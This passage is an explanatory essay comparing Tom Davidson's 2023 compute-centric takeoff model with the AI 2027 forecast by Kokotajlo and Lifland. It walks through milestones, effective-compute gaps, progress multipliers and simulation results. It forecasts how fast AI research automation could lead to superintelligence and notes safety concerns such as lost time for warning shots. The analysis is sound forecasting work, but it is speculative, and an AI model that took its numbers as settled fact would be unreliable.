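# Why AI 2027 forecasts a faster takeoff than the 2023 compute-centric model

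## The two forecasts and the terms they use

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing some valuable work to outperforming people at practically all of it. Its length depends on a feedback loop. AI can do AI research, so better AI may lead to still better AI sooner. The 2023 compute-centric model forecasts a median takeoff of about three years, while AI 2027, published in 2025, forecasts a median of about one year.

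There is no agreed definition of when takeoff starts and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used world economic output, calling takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2023 forecast, considered several definitions in the full study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, and separated two ideas that people often confuse. Capabilities takeoff, the subject of both forecasts, is how fast AI itself improves. Impact takeoff is how fast AI changes the world. Regulation, for example, could delay those changes for decades after the capabilities arrive.

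The difference between one year and three matters because people could use the extra time to notice a problem, test a fix and act on it. One of Davidson's examples is warning shots, meaning clear early evidence that AI is dangerous, which help more if they come years before the point of no return. Another is safety research on AI that closely resembles a dangerous system but can't yet do serious harm. This research is probably very valuable, and a fast takeoff leaves little time for it. A faster takeoff also concentrates power, since fewer companies and countries can keep up.

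The story that accompanies the 2025 forecast has two endings. In the more hopeful one, the leading company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. The switch works, but the company has only a few months' lead over its rivals and can't properly verify this. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that the team had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic.

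### Where the forecasts come from

Davidson worked on the first forecast at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, June 2023) forecasts how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The framework is "compute-centric" because it assumes that people could have trained human-level AI with 2020 algorithms if they had enough computing power, and that better algorithms since then only reduce the amount needed.

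That assumption comes from Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra on when such AI might arrive. Bio Anchors combined the computing power that training would take with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce this requirement, and the rate at which training runs grow. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's post about the draft of the new study, lists two major changes. Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates, whereas Davidson made their progress depend on how much money and effort goes into research. He also let AI take over research tasks gradually, starting well before it reaches human level. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the resulting simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which the research group programmed and put online with adjustable inputs.

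The second forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), starts much further along in AI development. It assumes that AI has already overtaken the best engineers at the coding involved in AI research, and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Their forecast is one of several supplements to *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The two wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

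The people behind the two forecasts have worked together. Davidson thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for feedback on the 2023 study, and credits Kokotajlo with writing most of the post's explanation of the framework.

Lifland told AXRP that the team worked on the 2025 takeoff forecast fairly late, when making the story run twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but it mostly sets out the authors' reasoning and did not generate the story. The title uses the year they thought most likely, and their median dates were somewhat later.

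Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the coding milestone arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story. This assumption shortens their takeoff forecast. As Lifland explained on the podcast, if AI masters coding that early, then getting there took relatively little computing power and few new ideas, and the remaining steps probably need less of both too. Their one-year median therefore applies to a world where AI has already progressed quickly. Davidson's simulations also produce faster takeoffs when human-level AI is easier to build, but the 2023 model's median covers a much wider range of scenarios. In half of them, full automation comes after 2043 or not at all.

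### Compute, software and effective compute

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. "Compute" means the supply of these operations. The AI Futures Project estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each of which is a factor of ten. For example, a 10,000-fold increase is four OOMs.

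More compute generally makes a model more capable, and so do better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures how few operations an algorithm needs to get a given result. Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms became ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP in 2025 would achieve as much as ten FLOP did in 2020.

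Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. For the next model, it spends four times as much money on chips that deliver 25% more operations per dollar, so its physical compute rises fivefold. Its researchers have also found a training method that needs only half as many operations. The new model therefore has ten times the effective compute of the old one, an increase of one order of magnitude (OOM). OOMs add when the underlying factors multiply, so about 0.7 of this OOM came from physical compute and 0.3 from software.

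Real software progress has lately been faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared many models on a common capability scale and found that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year, which is software progress of nearly 0.8 OOMs a year.

The two forecasts use "hardware" and "software" somewhat differently. For Davidson, hardware progress means more FLOP per dollar, and the money spent on a training run is a separate quantity. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "hardware" for the total amount of computing power, however a company obtained it. Their "software" includes data as well as algorithms, while Davidson's model doesn't represent data separately. Davidson also counts every algorithmic advance as a saving of compute. *AI 2027*, which attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, also includes advances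 that produce something new in kind, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models.

### The milestones

Davidson's milestones cover cognitive tasks across the whole economy. A cognitive task is any work that a human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and a good part of manual work. For example, a plumber who looks at a leak and decides how to fix it is doing cognitive tasks. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

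AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority. AI can "readily automate" the task if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion a day of similar quality. The milestone depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

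Davidson estimates that AI able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. World output is about $100 trillion, about half of it pays for human labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. One or two lucky successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

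All but the last of Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestones concern a single occupation, research at a leading AI company. A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI system that such a company could use to run 30 agents per human researcher on 5% of its compute, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers could run 30,000 agents, each finishing in an hour a job that would take its best coder 30 hours. The coding includes setting up and running experiments, but not deciding which experiments are worth running or what their results mean, a skill that AI researchers call research taste.

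A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has research taste, and does the whole job of the best human researcher at the same speed and in the same numbers as the superhuman coder. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is twice as far ahead of the company's best researcher as that researcher is ahead of the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the SIAR's must be worth nine times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has the same kind of lead at every cognitive task, measured against the best professionals in each whole field rather than in one company.

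### The headline results

Davidson's main result comes from 10,000 runs of the simulation, each with different values drawn for the uncertain inputs. In the median run, 2.9 years pass between the 20% and 100% milestones. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, a tenth take less than 0.8 years and a tenth take more than 12.5. After allowing for factors the model leaves out, such as delays in putting AI to use and the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, Davidson settled on a personal median of 3 years.

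Kokotajlo and Lifland give a date for each milestone on the assumption that training compute stops growing once the superhuman coder arrives.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the *AI 2027* story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | – | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
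| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The AI 2027 forecast has a median of 13 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence, but in its story this takes nine months. The authors kept adjusting their estimates after fixing the story's dates, and given how uncertain the estimates are, they consider those dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

The ranges overlap considerably. Between a tenth and a fifth of Davidson's runs go from 20% to 100% within a year, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval for superintelligence extends past the end of the century. Both forecasts also depend on personal judgment. Davidson described his personal probabilities in the 2023 study as "still massively in flux", and in December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The distance between the medians still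 needs explaining, because both forecasts are careful attempts at a similar question by people who had read and commented on each other's work.

The two forecasts differ partly because they cover different stretches of progress. Davidson's ends at AI that could do all human cognitive work, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's starts with AI that excels at one part of AI research and ends at superintelligence. The rest of the gap has three suspected causes: how much more effective compute each forecast requires, how fast software improves once AI does the research, and whether the supply of computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

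## How the 2023 model turns an effective-compute gap into years

The 2023 model essentially estimates how long effective compute in the world's largest training run will take to grow by the effective FLOP gap. This gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. A smaller gap or faster growth in effective compute shortens the forecast.

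Davidson gets the effective compute of that run by multiplying three quantities:

> effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

Software counts as 1 for 2020 algorithms. Since OOMs add when factors multiply,

> takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ (growth in software + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in spending)

with the gap in OOMs and the growth rates in OOMs a year.

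The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with a gap of six OOMs. Software and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40% a year and spending grows at 30%, for a total of 110%. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.1 each year, or about three (0.5 OOMs). Crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

The formula gives the time until AI can perform the tasks, which may come before there is enough computing power to automate them. The difference rarely matters in the simulation, because a world that can train such an AI can also run a great many copies of it. With the model's best-guess inputs, there would be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion human-level AIs.

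### The evidence for a gap of four OOMs

Davidson's best guess is that the gap is four OOMs (a factor of 10,000), but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Neither kind of AI existed when he wrote, so he had to rely on indirect evidence.

He borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape flooded by a rising tide. The water level stands for effective compute, and the gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it. The gap is large if a few peaks are much higher than the rest of the land.

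One way to estimate the effective-compute gap is to look at how much AI has improved with more compute. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2, and the *Takeoff speeds report* credits better algorithms with a further factor of three. Together these make a jump of about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and anyone who tried both models could see the improvement. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of language-based tasks would need about two more jumps of that size to do all of them, which suggests a gap of five OOMs. He subtracted one OOM because newer training methods get more out of extra compute, then added it back because the whole economy involves more varied work than language tasks do.

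He got a similar figure from test scores. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how successive GPT models would do on a set of benchmarks, and the projected scores passed 90% on the easiest benchmark four to five OOMs before they did on the hardest.

The gap could also be large because some tasks require much longer training exercises. Bio Anchors uses the term "horizon length" for roughly how long an AI has to work on something before anyone can tell whether it did well. If ten-second exercises are enough to train AI for 20% of tasks, but the rest require month-long exercises, then each of those takes over 100,000 times as much computation, and the gap is more than five OOMs. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he wasn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept or that it would differ much between the two kinds of AI.

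Davidson also estimated a smaller gap using studies of brain volume and IQ, from which he concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is the same as 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points. He thought a gain of that size, from an IQ of 45 to 155, would easily take someone from being able to do less than 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, because it does ten times as much calculation on each of ten times as many examples. If AI gains as much from size as people do, the gap is only two OOMs. By assuming a narrower IQ range and less extra training data, he could get it down to half an OOM.

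This is a heroic extrapolation, as Davidson admits, and it treats intelligence as a single scale. Computers' abilities have never fit such a scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. If AI is much better at some tasks than others, it could automate 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. The same problem affects the comparisons with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, and with Go. Four to nine doublings of training compute covered the range from an intermediate amateur to the world's best Go player, but that is evidence from only one game.

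Another reason to expect a small gap is that it's hard to automate part of a job. Suppose AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Somebody still has to prepare the plan and check the result, so a company might not use the AI until it can do nearly the whole job. With only a year allowed for reorganising the work, the 20% milestone might then come shortly before the 100% one.

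Finally, the gap can't be larger than the distance between existing AI and full automation. Davidson's median estimate for full automation is a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He doubted that 10²⁷, about 300 times the largest run of the time, would be enough for 20% automation, so the gap is at most nine OOMs. The bound is much tighter if human-level AI is easier to build. If full automation takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, his best guess for the gap falls to two or three OOMs, and if it takes 10³⁸ or more, the guess rises to five or six.

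The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a rough score for how much each kind of evidence should count, from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Upper limit | 5 |
| Limited abilities of AI in 2022 | Upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task, such as benchmarks | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task, such as language or Go | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
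| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

None of this is strong evidence, and Davidson thinks it can only "weakly inform" the choice. The estimates from AI and from brains differ by a factor of 100 or more, so four OOMs is a compromise between them. The GPT comparison rests largely on his own impression of two language models.

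### Eight years if people do all the research

To estimate the speed, Davidson first imagined that companies use each new AI only for demonstrations, so that investment rises rapidly but people still do all the research. He expected effective compute to grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, partly because companies could put a rising share of the world's AI chips into a single training run, and then by about 0.4 OOMs a year once that share reached its practical limit.

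If the rising share covers one of the four OOMs, the other three have to come from better software, better chips and more chips. At 0.4 OOMs a year, that takes about eight years, so the average speed over the whole gap is 0.5 OOMs a year. If the gap were only two OOMs, the rising share would still cover one, and the other would take two to three years. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by about two-thirds.

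This is also how the most extreme takeoffs could happen. In one scenario from the *Takeoff speeds report*, a company buys most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC and uses the chips for a training run 100 times larger than any before. If the gap is two OOMs or less, that one run could cross it. The scenario becomes impossible if companies scale up their training runs before AI reaches the 20% milestone, because no spare chips remain to buy.

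Davidson describes his estimates of investment and its effects as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". His estimate of software progress now looks especially slow. He had software efficiency doubling every 2.2 years, or about 0.13 OOMs a year, but Epoch AI later estimated that it grows sixfold a year, or nearly 0.8 OOMs. With the later figure, the toy model takes about three years instead of eight, even though AI still does none of the research. Davidson deliberately chose a low number. Most of the available measurements came from tasks like image recognition, where researchers can test ideas quickly, and he expected slower progress on something no one had done before.

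### What changes when AI joins in

The Full Takeoff Model includes several complications that the toy model leaves out. For example, it separates the chips made each year from the total stock in use, which takes time to catch up when production expands. If people still do all the research, these complications lengthen the best-guess takeoff from 8 years to about 12.

The simulation then lets AI do some of the work. It moves forward in steps of time, and every step goes through the same calculation:

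1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and training spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Look up the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with this much effective compute can perform, and check that there is enough computing power to replace the people who do them.
3. Work out how much gets done in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy when AI does the automated tasks and people concentrate on the others.
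4. Increase software and FLOP per dollar according to the amount of research, and increase training spending as the economy grows and devotes more of its output to AI. Start the next step with the new values.

In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks when the largest training run reaches 10³² effective FLOP, and all of them at 10³⁶. Suppose the largest run grows from 10³² by 0.6 OOMs over the next year. On the simulation's curve, AI can then perform about 30% of tasks. It therefore does more of the research, and effective compute grows by more than 0.6 OOMs the year after.

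In this loop, better software makes the next training run more effective, so AI can do more kinds of task, and lets companies run more copies of AI on the same chips. AI's contribution multiplies the human one. If people double their hardware research and AI doubles it again, the total is four times what it was. Economic growth has a smaller effect. If world output grows by 7% a year instead of 3%, spending on the largest training run grows about 4 percentage points faster.

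At first, though, AI contributes little to research. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that the growth in AI's research input overtakes the growth in human input when AI can do roughly 25% of the tasks, or somewhat later if the remaining tasks slow down the rest. Takeoff starts close to that point. Davidson sets slightly lower training requirements for research tasks, so when AI can automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might already be able to automate 40% of those in AI research.

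In Davidson's model, investment changes abruptly at "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. That much automation could be worth about $3 trillion a year, and he assumes that companies and governments would then realise what is at stake. Research spending follows its existing trend before wake-up and grows faster afterwards, when companies also quickly devote more of the world's chips to training and to running AI researchers. Takeoff begins well after wake-up, at 20% of tasks, so the investment boom is normally under way by then. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky" because the simulation simply changes the growth rates at a threshold, without modelling how investors weigh costs and profits.

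Adding AI's work to the simulation shortens the best-guess takeoff from 12 years to about 5. Most of the acceleration comes late. In the median run, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, every 1.2 years when it is two years away, and every 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, when it is one year away.

### From one scenario to 10,000

The five-year figure comes from a single set of inputs. The range comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, in which Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each input is equally likely to fall between Davidson's best guess and a value that makes takeoff slower, or between his best guess and a value that makes takeoff faster. Some inputs tend to move together, so when spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too.

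This brings the median down to three years, for two reasons. First, the program rejects combinations of inputs that contradict what was already known about AI. For example, if full automation took 10³⁰ FLOP and the gap were seven OOMs, 10²³ FLOP would be enough to automate 20% of tasks. Companies had already trained models with more than that, and those models couldn't automate nearly so much. The program draws new inputs whenever the current ones imply that existing AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This mostly rules out large gaps, so the median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3 and the median takeoff from five years to about four. Second, the program allows for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work, which shortens the median takeoff by another year.

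Davidson's adjusted estimates spread out more than the simulated results.

| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also made takeoffs about 30% longer to allow for delays in deploying AI and for tasks like gathering data. The two adjustments nearly cancel out in the middle of the distribution but make very short and very long takeoffs more likely. Neither accounts for an unusually large effort to slow down because of AI's dangers.

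To see which inputs matter most, he moved each one from its slow-takeoff value to its fast-takeoff value and left the others alone. In order of importance for takeoff speed, they are:

1. how much effective compute full automation requires
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how far researchers get in each other's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress
4. the returns to software research
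5. how much easier it is to automate AI research than other work
6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold up research
7. how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

One reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* picked out the effective-compute gap as the most important input. The compute needed for full automation also affects takeoff, both by limiting how large the gap can be and by affecting how fast companies cross it. If human-level AI is easy to build, companies reach the 20% milestone while their largest training runs still use a small share of the world's chips, so they can then scale up very quickly.

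The last item on the list could bring full automation much closer. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought longer thinking might reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs. Including this in the best-guess scenario makes full automation arrive about five years earlier.

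### Limitations and objections

The simulation has no input for data. AI companies need good examples and practice environments as well as chips, and a shortage of them could slow progress. Davidson replies that accounting for data could speed up or slow down progress, depending on how quickly companies can produce more of it. He suggests that a fuller model might let companies cross the gap with either more compute or better data. Investment and help from AI would probably speed up data production too. But the supply of good data, unlike effective compute, was not already doubling every one to three years, so much of the objection remains.

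AI in the simulation also starts work as soon as it is good enough. Real organisations take time to adopt new technology, which delays AI's contribution to research and slows takeoff. Davidson expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, where delays matter most, because these face fewer regulations than consumer products and don't have to win over customers who distrust AI. He also notes that the definition of "readily" already allows up to a year for the necessary adjustments. He expects much longer delays in the economy as a whole. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and doing more than 95% of them, provided that it remains under human control.

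A similar assumption is that when AI takes over a task, the workers who did it move instantly to tasks that still need them. This is reasonable if AI takes over parts of jobs and people carry on with the rest, but less so if whole occupations disappear and a former programmer, say, has to retrain as a chip designer.

The assumption of smooth progress has drawn attention because older arguments for a fast takeoff often involved a sudden breakthrough. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing. He gives about a 6% chance that, around human level, AI makes more than ten years of progress at the previous rate all at once. He also argues that takeoff could be fast without a jump. Even with smooth progress, he gives a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, since the gap may be small and AI may be improving very quickly by then.

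The curve that converts effective compute into automated tasks has a less obvious problem. The inputs fix only two points on it, at 20% and 100%, and Davidson fills in the others with what the *Takeoff speeds report* calls "a pretty hacky method". The simulation spaces all the thresholds in proportion to the gap between those two points, including the thresholds below 20%. Suppose someone raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps the requirement for 20% at 10³². The gap widens from four OOMs to seven, and the threshold for 5% automation falls by about one OOM. Making full automation harder therefore moves wake-up about two and a half years earlier.

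This could make sense if a wide spread in difficulty among the hardest tasks comes with a wide spread among the easiest. But it could easily be wrong, for example if language models handle the first 20% of tasks and the rest require an entirely different and more expensive kind of training. In that case, setting the early thresholds separately lengthens the simulated takeoff from 8.6 to 11 years.

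The list of tasks is another simplification. Davidson's milestones refer to the work people did in 2020, but automation creates new kinds of work, and AI might be bad at some of it. He handles this by letting the tasks AI can't do become more important as it takes over the others, so that they can stand in for new ones. But the compute needed for full automation then depends on which jobs exist when it arrives, so choosing that input already requires a forecast of how AI will change the economy.

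Applying the simulation's results to the real world requires a further argument, even if every input is right. For example, Davidson concludes that if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner, because a wider gap puts the 20% milestone within reach earlier and gives AI longer to help with research. This happens in the simulation when only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap in reality might also change other things. If the last tasks are hard to automate because they depend on messy human workflows, the same workflows could limit how much early AI speeds up research, and full automation could come later.

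Another reason for caution is that in chess, Go and checkers, AI took decades to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Davidson includes this in his strongest case for a slow takeoff, as a reason to doubt any framework in which AI crosses the human range at most valuable work in under ten years. Progress in those games may have taken so long because the projects had much less money, AI didn't help with the research, and the range from beginner to champion is far wider than the range from the weakest paid professional to the champion. The effective-compute gap may also be at the high end of his estimates. He left the question open and called it very important for further research.

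## How AI 2027 gets from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in a year

Davidson's model measures the distance to full automation in effective compute, while Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance between milestones in years of human work. For each pair of neighbouring milestones, they estimate how long researchers would take to get from one to the next without AI help, and how many times faster the work goes with it. If people alone would need four years and AI speeds them up tenfold, the step takes about five months.

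Under the forecast's median inputs, people working without AI would take about 118 years to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence (ASI), but with AI doing much of the research, it would take less than 11 months.

### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

Human-only time is how long a company's researchers would take to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if the company had just built a superhuman coder but couldn't use it to do research. The researchers can still run experiments on the coder and have it generate training data, but they have to come up with the ideas and write the code themselves. The team stays the same size, the company gets no more chips, and it can't use more computation to train a new model than it used to train the coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask the same question about getting from the SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and from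 the SIAR to ASI.

AI 2027's median estimates are 4 years from SC to SAR, 19 years from SAR to SIAR and 95 years from SIAR to ASI. It also gives a 15% chance that the SC is already a SAR, in which case the first step takes no time.

The progress multiplier is the number of weeks of unaided work that can be done in one week with AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it at 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the team based such speedups partly on its own list of ways AI could help and partly on a survey of AI researchers.

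As Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out, a multiplier of 250 means that AI improves 250 times as fast as it would if people worked without AI at the same point in the research, not 250 times as fast as it does today. By then, people may already have found the easy improvements. If unaided progress had slowed to a tenth of its present rate, AI would improve 25 times as fast as it does now. Lifland told AXRP that this is why the calculation can combine the two numbers. Both describe the same stage of research, so people with and without AI face the same diminishing returns.

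### Where the four years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 and 95 years from a formula for diminishing returns, but they estimate the 4 years directly. How long people would need for that step depends on why the superhuman coder lacks research taste.

| Situation when the first SC arrives | Probability | Human-only time to SAR (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The SC is already a SAR, or very close | 15% | 0 years |
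| It needs new training environments that take no more compute | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| It needs new training environments that take more compute | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| Researchers have to solve a scientific problem first | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The case for zero years starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for computers, and vice versa. This makes it difficult to guess which skill AI will master last. AI might acquire research taste along with coding because both rely on the same habits, such as planning and noticing when you're stuck, and a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in what they know.

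More probably, the company hasn't trained the AI on the right kind of exercise. Its engineers would then have to build new ones, in which the AI manages a team of superhuman coders, tries to improve on the best published result, or predicts how an experiment will turn out. In another exercise, an AI whose training data ended six months ago would have to pick the most promising breakthroughs since then.

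It's hard to find reliable answers to train against for many of these tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this could be a huge obstacle, but they note that some coding tasks have the same problem. No simple test can confirm that a program is clean, secure and does what the scientist in charge wanted. Whatever method worked for coding might therefore work for research with small changes.

If training on the new exercises takes no more compute than before, the delay is just the time needed to design, build and test them. It could take much more compute, for example if large teams of AIs have to work through projects that last years of simulated time instead of months. The thought experiment allows no extra compute, so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms.

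In the remaining case, better exercises aren't enough. Research might require an AI that learns from far fewer examples than existing designs need. Or judging whether a study contributes to its field might be so different from checking whether code passes its tests that researchers have to invent new training methods. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect solving such problems to take years but not decades, and compare them with the barriers that researchers overcame between AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play. They also argue that most obstacles serious enough to rule out a SAR in 2027 would have ruled out an SC in 2027 too, and the forecast assumes that the SC has arrived.

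AI 2027 combines these cases by assigning a 15% chance to zero years. Otherwise, it uses a distribution with a median of 4 years, an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years and a long upper tail. Counting the zeros, the median is about 3.4 years.

The estimate has some historical support. In a comment on the AI blog Interconnects, a reader who finds the scenario plausible argued that people would need roughly 3 to 10 years, not 30. The reader said that machine learning went from AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, to GPT-4 in ten years, and that the gap from SC to SAR feels much smaller. But the reader acknowledged that growing compute drove much of that decade's progress, and the thought experiment doesn't allow compute to grow. The blog's author replied that the estimate wasn't well grounded. The reader agreed, but said that anyone forecasting the future has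 to guess at such questions, and knew of no better approach.

### Turning 118 years into months

AI improves during each step, so the multiplier rises too. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so the multiplier grows by the same factor over each equal share of the work. From SC to SAR, for example, it grows by a factor of roughly 2.2 in each half of the work, from 5 to about 11 and then to 25.

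Each small piece of work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that moment. Adding up the pieces gives a formula for the calendar time T of a whole step:

> T = H × (1/mA − 1/mB) ÷ ln(mB/mA)

Here H is the human-only time, mA and mB are the multipliers at the start and end, and ln is the natural logarithm. For SC to SAR, H is 4 years and the multipliers are 5 and 25, so the step takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 4 × 0.16 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.40 years.

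The early part of the step takes most of this time. The first year's worth of human work takes 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the fourth 18.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years (4.8 months) | 10× |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years (3.6 months) | 64× |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years (1.9 months) | 590× |
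| Total | 118 years | 5 to 2,000 | 10.3 months | 140× |

AI 2027 estimates that humans working without AI would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. That is only 3% of the total human-only work, but almost half of the forecast's calendar time. Getting from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence would take them 95 years, which is 80% of the work but less than a fifth of the calendar time. Doubling the 95-year estimate would lengthen the forecast by only two months, while doubling the four-year estimate would add nearly five months, even if the later estimates stayed the same.

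The result also depends heavily on the multiplier continuing to rise. With a constant multiplier of 5, the 118 years of work would take almost 24 years. If the multiplier rose only when AI reached each milestone, it would take just under two years. Letting it also rise between milestones cuts that time by more than half. If every multiplier were half as large, the takeoff would take twice as long.

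### Why the simulated median is longer

In the simulation, which draws different human-only times for each run, the median takeoff lasts 13 months, about three months longer than the calculation above. The individual steps don't explain the difference, because their simulated medians match the formula once the 15% chance of a zero is included. Those medians are 0.3 years from SC to SAR, 0.3 from SAR to SIAR and 0.16 from SIAR to ASI.

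The extra months appear because the medians of long-tailed steps don't add up to the median of their total. A step can run over its median by much more than it can run under it, and one slow step is enough to make the whole takeoff slow. Suppose three independent steps each have a 60% chance of taking 2 months and a 40% chance of taking 20. Their medians add up to 6 months, but all three steps are quick only about 22% of the time, and the median total is 24 months.

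The effect is much smaller in the forecast because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that if people would take unusually long to build the SAR, they would probably take unusually long to get beyond it too. If the lengths of the steps were perfectly correlated, the median total would equal the sum of their medians.

### How uncertain the forecast is

The forecast for artificial superintelligence (ASI) ranges from June 2027 to after 2100. Little of that range comes from the step to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which takes less than a year in nine runs out of ten. The 80% interval for getting from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is about two weeks to around six years. (Kokotajlo and Lifland print 56 years as the upper end, but this is probably a misprint for 5.6, because in their summary nine in ten runs have reached SIAR by 2034.) For SIAR to ASI, the interval is four days to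 over a century.

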